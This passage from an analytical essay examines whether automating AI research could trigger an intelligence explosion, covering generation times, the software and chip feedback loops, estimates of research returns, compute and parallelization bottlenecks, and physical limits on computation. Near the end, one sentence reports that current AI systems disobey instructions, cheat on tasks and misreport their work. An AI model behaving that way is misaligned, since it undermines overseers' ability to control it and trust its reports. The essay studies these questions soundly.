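Solomonoff's series corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in the research equation, which makes s equal to 2. It therefore assumes that better chips never get harder to invent. But as Ord points out, the chip industry has needed more and more labour and capital to sustain its doublings. This alone would make the series take longer.

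Ord's more general objection applies to every equation of this type with s above 1. These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. But AI research proceeds in turns. An AI system works out how to improve its successor, then someone has to train the successor, and only then can the successor begin its own research. Ord calls the length of one turn the *generation time*.

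It makes a large difference whether A grows in separate turns or continuously. Suppose that A starts at 1 and that every turn adds A² to it. A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If each turn takes three months, A passes 3 million in 15 months, but it is still finite on every date. In the continuous version, where A rises at a rate of A² per three months, it becomes infinite after three months.

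Ord proves that growth in turns becomes infinite by some date only if A has no upper limit and the turns shorten quickly enough for their lengths to add up to a finite time, as Solomonoff's do. If the *n*th turn took 1/*n* years, the turns would shrink towards zero, but too slowly. A million of them would take 14.4 years and the total would have no limit, so A couldn't become infinite by any date, however much each turn added to it. If the *n*th turn took 1/*n*² years, infinitely many would fit into about 20 months, and A would become infinite in that time even if each turn added only 1.

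When improvement comes in separate steps, growth is typically faster than exponential but never infinite. Ord imagines an AI system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the pattern continued for a year, the system would improve about 310-fold, but it would never become infinitely good. Someone who fitted the simple equation to the first few months would wrongly predict a date when it did.

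Eth and Davidson had already considered whether training time would delay an intelligence explosion, and they think training runs might keep getting shorter. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. Developers would have to use part of each efficiency gain to speed up training, leaving less for enlarging the model. This answer is reasonable for the first few runs, but the 40th would have to take less than a day, and later runs even less.

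Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can already take just seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the program that supplies a model with instructions and tools. But a better scaffold can improve the system only so much if the model inside never changes. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

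Suppose no doubling of computer speed can take less than three months. The doubling times in Solomonoff's series become 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and then 3 months for every later doubling. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed doubles four times a year, which is exponential growth of 16-fold a year.

Four doublings a year is not unprecedented, since Eth and Davidson's rough guess for AI software in 2025, including gains in ability, was the same rate. Once generations can't get any shorter, the pace depends on how much each one achieves. If every three-month generation multiplied A by ten, A would rise 10,000-fold in a year.

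Ord suggests that an explosion might go through the following phases, which he numbers from zero:

0. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at its old rate.
1. AI does more and more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its floor. A grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
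3. A approaches some ceiling, and the curve flattens.

Phase 2 assumes that each turn still improves A by the same proportion. Ord finds this plausible, though if each turn added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. On this account, superintelligence could arrive suddenly even if A never grew towards infinity, as long as phases 1 and 2 raised A enough.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

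So far C has been constant and AI has improved only software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish this loop from two others that would raise C as well:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delays in one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and everything else apart from the chips | About three months to train a leading model, and much less for improvements made after training |
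| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Months to adapt the factories, then many months to print a large stock of chips |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory |

A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but a small batch of better chips makes little difference next to all the chips already in use. Davidson and colleagues use Nvidia's sales of AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months, to estimate the delay before a new design makes a large difference. At that rate, factories need roughly a year to make as many chips as they had made in all the years before. AI developers would benefit sooner if they used a larger share of the new chips for their biggest training runs.

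Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research happens entirely on computers, and the laboratories that would automate it already have records of how their staff work. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but much of the knowledge passes between specialists inside other companies, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production needs capable robots for everything from mining the raw materials to running the factory, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

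Of the three, only the software loop has turns short enough to take AI from the human level to superintelligence within months. Each turn would also have to bring a large improvement. Even the software loop looks too slow for what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff. Davidson and colleagues think one is very unlikely now, since computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months. They add that in a published model of takeoff speed, a takeoff lasts months even under very aggressive assumptions.

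The delays in the other loops might shrink as AI improves manufacturing. Davidson and colleagues note that fruit flies grow from egg to adult in about a week and lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions the total amount of fly brain could double in roughly a day. This shows that nature can copy computing machinery far faster than any chip factory does. But a fly's brain can't run any program we choose, and someone would first have to invent factories that can copy themselves as quickly as flies do. The early cycles of that research would still take as long as cycles take today.

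The slower loops could still produce an acceleration that software alone can't sustain, because their returns add up, as Davidson and colleagues explain in their note on acceleration. Suppose that doubling the cumulative research on both software and chips yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but AI labour is the product CA, so it doubles 1.3 times. That is more than enough to sustain the next round of research, although that round would still have to wait for the chip factories.

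Davidson and colleagues consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip technology are together too weak to accelerate AI progress, which speeds up only once robots are building factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and later becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows until the chip feedback loops catch up. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the chip feedback loops before the software gains run out. In the first two scenarios, significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. A sudden superintelligence therefore requires something like the third scenario, or a starting point so advanced that three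 orders of magnitude are enough.

### More labour or higher intelligence

In the equation L = CA, a higher A lets the same chips run more AI researchers but doesn't make any of them more intelligent. After ten doublings, a thousand AI researchers have become about a million, each no more able than before. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and says an important gap remains because the model doesn't describe an explosion of intelligence. In Bostrom's terms, it would lead to a collective superintelligence, or to a speed superintelligence if the developers ran each copy faster instead of running more copies.

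Eth and Davidson convert gains in ability into an equivalent increase in the number of copies of the AI. If a new ability raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. The conversion works only if some number of copies could match the new ability.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that often no number of weaker researchers could match a better one. Its example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If Jones's equation held for AI research, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and he seems right, since extra students wouldn't necessarily supply the one good idea that a problem needs.

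His alternative divides AI research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Write α for the share of tasks that AI can do and σ for how easily one task can replace another, where 0 means not at all. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed what the human researchers would produce alone multiplied by

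1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, this limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90% of them. If σ is 0, every task is indispensable and the limits are only 2 and 10. The limit is 2 when AI does half the tasks because people can then spend at most twice as much time on each of the others.

If only capability improves, AI learns new tasks but the AI workforce doesn't grow, so the same workforce must cover more tasks. Total research cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour. A laboratory with 100 researchers and AI labour worth another 900 can reach at most ten times its original output, however many tasks its AI learns.

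A lasting acceleration therefore needs both kinds of improvement. Suppose that each 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ%. Each kind of improvement then has its own returns to research:

- for efficiency, λη/β
- for capability, λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Both must exceed 1, and the smaller one determines how growth behaves in the long run. (When A itself measures efficiency, η is 1 and the first expression is Eth and Davidson's r.) If the returns were 1.4 for efficiency and 0.8 for capability, growth might be rapid at first but would eventually slow down, as in the last column of the worked example, because people couldn't keep up with the tasks left to them. Tadepalli's data are too rough to show whether both exceed 1, which they did in 49% of his simulation runs.

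Capability in Tadepalli's sense is the number of human research tasks that AI can do, so it reaches its maximum when AI can do everything that people can, and it doesn't measure intelligence beyond that. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing research directions, his model would treat this as a gain in efficiency, so within each task, better work would again be interchangeable with more work. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. His model also always leaves some tasks to people, whereas L = CA assumes that AI does everything. The two models may describe different stages, since the human bottleneck would disappear once AI could do the last task.

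Ord regards the efficiency explosion as roughly a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. This is a fair point about how much research they could do, but it doesn't guarantee that they would find a more intelligent design. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make a system built like today's excel at every intellectual task, since much recent progress has come from training on problems where a program can check the answer.

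An efficiency explosion might still be enough to make the claim about Earth as a whole true, if the AI workforce grew until it could do more than everyone else combined. That workforce could produce a single mind that thinks better than any human only if it also discovered how to build one.

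## Do diminishing returns stop the acceleration?

Software progress accelerates only if the returns to research, r, are above 1, meaning that each doubling of research more than doubles software efficiency. Sceptics argue that progress gets harder in nearly every field and that AI is unlikely to be an exception. Progress probably does get harder, but whether it accelerates depends on how quickly that happens and on whether AI researchers would run short of something else first, such as chips for their experiments.

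### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest discoveries are made first, and later ones take longer. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

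Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping chips improving at the same rate took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

An eighteenfold fall is a mild case of diminishing returns and leaves room for acceleration. In those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of about 5, far above the break-even value of 1. Each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Suppose that chips had designed their own successors, so that every doubling in performance also doubled the research workforce. After ten doublings the workforce would have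 been about a thousand times as large, but the next doubling would have taken less than four times as much work as the first.

This comparison makes the software loop look slightly stronger than it is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that Bloom and colleagues measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. If the number of researchers grew but the equipment stayed the same, r would be lower.

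Thorstad argues that even a slow decline in returns becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the workforce also compounds in this loop. He also argues that AI researchers can't escape the decline, because easy discoveries run short no matter who does the research. This seems right too, though a growing number of researchers can still make more discoveries each year for a long time. His examples show that r is finite, but not that it is below 1. Drug research has evidently fared much worse than chip design, so we can't infer r for AI from either field.

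He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". That much progress could be enough for an AI to become more intelligent than any known mind.

### Bostrom's use of Moore's law

Thorstad's criticism is more effective against a particular argument in Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimization power, by the system's *recalcitrance*, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence:

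rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

If optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence I, and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I², so the growth exponent s is 2 and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

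He supposes this because computers had doubled in capacity about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant, since the chip industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. He also denies that a chip with twice as many transistors is twice as intelligent.

The first objection refutes Bostrom's premise but only slightly weakens the conclusion. If r for chips was about 5 and λ is 1, then β is about 0.2 and s falls from 2 to 1.8, so growth is still much faster than exponential. The second objection weakens the conclusion more, because the calculation applies only to transistors unless there is some link between transistors and intelligence.

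Bostrom also lists ways in which recalcitrance might stay low after a machine reaches the human level. Programmers could simplify an emulated brain so that it runs faster, train a system on more text, or give it more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three would probably help, but sees no reason to expect a long series of large gains from any of them. For example, training an AI on the entire Library of Congress might improve it a lot, but people already have the Library of Congress, and their gains from it have been limited. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough, or that a system might suddenly start to benefit from general reasoning. Thorstad replies that these suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's list as evidence, but current writers have better evidence because they can measure how AI software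 has improved.

### Chess and the logarithm

Another objection is that intelligence will not keep up with computing power, even if computing power keeps growing exponentially. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, performance improved only linearly while the computing power used grew exponentially. A chess program, for example, gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its computing power doubles.

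The computer scientist Edward Felten used the comparison with chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the rate at which a machine improves itself follows the logarithm of its intelligence, its growth is barely more than linear. As an equation,

dI/dt = log I

Suppose I starts at 2 and the logarithm is to base 2, so I rises at first by one unit a year. The first doubling takes about 16 months. At I = 1,024, the machine improves only ten times as fast as at the start, but it must gain another 1,024 units to double again, so the tenth doubling takes 97 years. All ten take about 222 years. Exponential growth that started at the same rate would produce ten doublings in 14 years.

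Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives two arguments against returns this poor. The first is that later steps in human evolution didn't take longer than earlier ones. The second is that people couldn't use their inventions to improve their own brains. Every record of diminishing returns in science therefore comes from researchers whose brains stayed much the same while the problems got harder. Progress might have looked very different if their brains had improved too.

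The first argument is weak for the reasons already given about language and culture. The second explains why the historical record may not apply to AI, but not how much better improved researchers would do.

A simpler problem with Felten's argument is that chess strength has never helped anyone build a chess program. Even if ratings are a fair scale, the chess record shows only how performance depends on computing power, not how fast a better AI researcher would improve AI. Assuming that research output follows the same logarithm would be a guess.

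Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of ability that had risen exponentially, and as of 2022 nobody had given him a plausible one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* now offers a candidate in the time horizons measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. These doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. The trend shows that exponential inputs can produce more than linear gains on at least one measure of useful work. It isn't evidence that AI is improving itself, because developers also spent exponentially more on computing over the same period.

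### Estimates of r for AI

The research equation uses software efficiency, so it doesn't need a scale of intelligence. Efficiency is usually measured by the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the computing, efficiency has tripled. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is about 0.5 to 2, a range that includes the break-even point of 1.

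Ho and Whitfill made newer estimates in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), an article for the research institute Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. For each field, they measured research effort by the number of papers published every year, then fitted the equation to those numbers and to existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown.

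*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with large uncertainty. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1.

The paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, uses these estimates to project how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all the research. The calculation goes as follows:

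1. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.
2. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.
3. The growth rate is ten times its original value after about 8.5 doublings, when software is roughly 360 times as efficient as at the start.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace, this takes some 17 months.

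A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The same equation reaches infinity only about two months later, so it can't describe events for long. The paper acknowledges this and says r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. It also assumes that neither computing power nor data slows the research.

One input, the λ of 1.40, looks wrong. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would surely duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call this kind of result unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. If r stays the same but λ is only 1, β is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The delay is modest, so the projection depends much more on r than on λ.

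Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data limit how reliably they can estimate r. A count of papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections (shortcuts that carry signals past some of a network's layers), which came largely from computer vision. For software efficiency, they had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress.

A second method, used to check the result, covers only OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of AI software grew about threefold. If computing accounts for two thirds of research spending and people for the rest, these figures put r at about 0.96. This method has a similar fault to the first, because it also leaves out work done elsewhere. OpenAI benefits from academic research, where staff and computing have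 probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the growth rate of total effort and raise r.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds several reasons why r might be wrong. Past estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Computing power also grew rapidly during the period they cover, and some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have come from bigger computers, in which case r would be lower when the stock of chips is fixed. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also treat greater ability as equivalent to more researchers, which may understate its value.

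The value of r is probably near 1, so a small error in estimating it could change the conclusion about whether progress accelerates. The central estimates favour acceleration, as long as the researchers have enough chips.

### Help from other fields

Progress in other fields can help sustain the acceleration of software research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model a network of research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), where progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips speed up software research. Higher economic output also funds more research, which creates a second feedback loop. Together, the two loops can offset diminishing returns in the individual sectors.

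*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also reports that, in the model, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle lead to an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. This weakens the general objection from diminishing returns. It gives less support to the idea of a sudden superintelligence, because the added feedback from hardware depends on chip factories and customers' budgets, which take years to respond.

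### When researchers run short of chips

AIs that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If their number grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, each has a thousandth as much computing for experiments. Perhaps they could make up for this by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress. If it is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels.

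Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case would mean for a loop with a fixed stock of chips. In the notation used so far, with γ for the weight of computing power in research, an explosion requires the following:

| Elasticity between labour and computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is greater than β, so r is above 1 |
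| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β |
| σ below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is very demanding. If ideas got easier to find as software improved, even a fixed number of human researchers would make faster-than-exponential progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company has a reason to use more computing and fewer people. How strongly it responds shows how easily it can replace one with the other. The data consist of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

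The answer depends entirely on how they measure computing. Their first version uses raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. A 1% rise in relative wages went with about 2.6% more research computing per employee, so researchers and computing seem easy to substitute for each other. Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, which cost more as models grow. It counts how many of these experiments the company could afford and gives a σ of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would make additional researchers useless without additional experiments.

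Better software doesn't remove the second kind of bottleneck. A given experiment needs less compute, but the largest training runs become more powerful by the same factor, so a test at the new frontier still takes the same share of the company's chips. If researchers could learn enough from tests a thousandth the size of the largest run, they could run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

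Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how they calculate the price of computing, and with another method σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 reverses the conclusion about an explosion.

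Perhaps the truth is near 1, which is the middle row of the table. There, a shortage of chips doesn't stop the researchers, but it reduces the returns to their labour. Ho and Whitfill put computing's weight at about two thirds, based on its share of research spending, and so divide all their estimates of r by three:

| Estimate | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Human researchers, allowing for a fixed stock of chips | 0.5 to 2 |
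| Ho and Whitfill, by field | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI only | Staff and computing power | about 0.96 |
| Ho and Whitfill, with chips held fixed | Either of the above, divided by three | 0.3 to 0.6 |

With this adjustment, every central estimate falls clearly below 1, and only the top of the interval for language models, at 3.21, stays above it. The difference between the second row and the last best summarizes the disagreement, because the same data imply that progress will either explode or fizzle out, depending on how much researchers need more chips.

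A fizzle could still begin with a burst of very fast progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a case in which σ is about 0.83, so computing limits research. Even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, software progress could then become at most about 30 times as fast. The standard formula for such cases gives a limit of 2⁵, or 32, if labour and computing have equal weight, and 1.5⁵, or about 8, if computing has a weight of two thirds.

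Even with diminishing returns, a thirtyfold speedup could produce large gains within weeks. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and that AI researchers speed up the work thirtyfold overnight but can't speed it up any further. With β at 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as long as the last. The first takes less than five days, and the first five take about eleven weeks, by which time software is 32 times as efficient. All ten doublings take two and a half years. Nobody knows how far a 32-fold gain in software efficiency would take a system that starts near the human level, or whether it would be enough to produce a superintelligence in those eleven weeks.

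More historical data probably won't settle how heavily research depends on computing power. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test is hard for outsiders to run, because checking a result at the frontier takes as much computing power as a frontier training run.

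### Data and tasks that resist automation

A shortage of any other essential input could slow the loop in the same way. Thorstad expects some steps to stay slow, including mining, energy supply and factory construction. These steps matter a great deal to the chip loops but much less to a loop that improves only software.

Training data might be a tighter limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that internet text is on track to become too scarce to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, and human experts may struggle to write useful examples for a system more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change a training method, run it and see whether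 the result improved. In biology, the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. An AI that improved only where checks are quick might therefore become a superhuman AI researcher well before it became a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires excellence in virtually all domains.

### How many researchers can work at once

The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more in a single step. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher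 or lower. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

Suppose a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 20 million. If λ is 0.5, which means many of them waste their effort, the research equation still predicts progress 100 times as fast from the first day. With enough researchers, it would predict any speed. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

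Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, models this objection. His example is a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*, and argues that research speed depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them all at the same time.

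AI research has two such limits. The first is that many computations must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods make a single run finish sooner. A laboratory also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed to hold them.

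The second limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing and use each other's results. Trammell expects AI to be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with everything the old ones know, without years of training, and can share their logs and code. Automation might therefore sharply increase the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But there would still be a limit, and raising it would take more research.

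What happens to the loop depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, nothing changes, and an explosion happens whenever r is above 1.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology it helps to develop, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

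An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model but no longer sufficient. He doesn't claim to know which of the three cases is real. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up in the past, and that a lack of researchers has been the bigger obstacle. That pattern may not hold for a workforce that grows ten-thousandfold at once. He still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion. He adds that AI researchers could become more intelligent, which the limit on numbers doesn't prevent. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI researchers think in more varied ways than a human team, although current copies share the same biases.

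This question seems fairly easy to test, unlike most in this debate. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Fixing the time lets them separate the effect of crowding from the problem's growing difficulty.

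### What AI companies have measured so far

The companies that would run such a loop already use AI for much of their research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its R&D that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

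These numbers measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Code is only part of research, so a company whose AI writes four fifths of its code doesn't necessarily make discoveries five times as fast. Anthropic also produced its 26% figure itself, using its own models to rate the work.

Suppose AI could do 26% of research tasks, with unlimited labour on each, and people had to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's formula for the human bottleneck, research would then be at most 2.2 times as fast as without AI, or at most 1.35 times as fast if every task were indispensable. These limits are only illustrative, since AI also helps people with the other 74%, but they suggest that a company could automate a quarter of its research without a dramatic change in pace. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit of 2.2 would rise to about 370. A small effect today is therefore poor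 evidence that the effect will still be small when AI does nearly everything.

Whether AI will get to 90% soon is uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists some impressive results. In one project, AI systems found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. In another, an automated pipeline came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. But current systems disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

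Writers looking at the same developments disagree about how close the loop is to sustaining itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI alone can keep speeding up AI progress, without growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. Drawing on their work, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the productivity gains from automation haven't reached the level needed to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

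The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more doubtful. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he calculates from the best current data that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. A tenfold gap could close while AI takes over the last tasks if the effect of automation rises as steeply near the end as Tadepalli's formula allows. But if experiments near the frontier are the real constraint, automating those tasks might barely reduce the gap.

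The most useful figures are internal to the companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes that governments consider requiring developers to report them, including how they divide research spending among human staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers. If a company shifted its spending heavily towards AI researchers and its software improved faster without more computing for experiments, this would be evidence that labour can replace chips. If the additional AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments, the low estimates of r would look much more credible.

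## How far physics lets computation grow

Even an accelerating feedback loop must eventually stop, and the argument's third premise is that no limit stops it too early. Physics sets several limits on computers that research can't change, but they are so far above what present machines can do that something else would almost certainly stop a sudden rise in intelligence first.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

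Computers turn electricity into heat, and some of that heat is unavoidable. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much:

heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If no other part of the computer holds it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

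To convert this into FLOP, we need to know how many bits a FLOP erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, reason that multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, which erases 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. One joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits, enough for at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

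Chips of the present type can't come close to that. Almost all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that it can reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of the time. One of their methods is based on the energy lost in the wires between transistors, which better transistors alone wouldn't reduce.

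According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the energy efficiency of the best AI chips doubles about every two years. At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years, and a three-million-fold improvement about 44 years.

Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit, at least on Earth. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin releases a hundredth as much heat as at room temperature, but a refrigerator has to pump that heat into room-temperature surroundings, which takes at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

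### Computing without erasing

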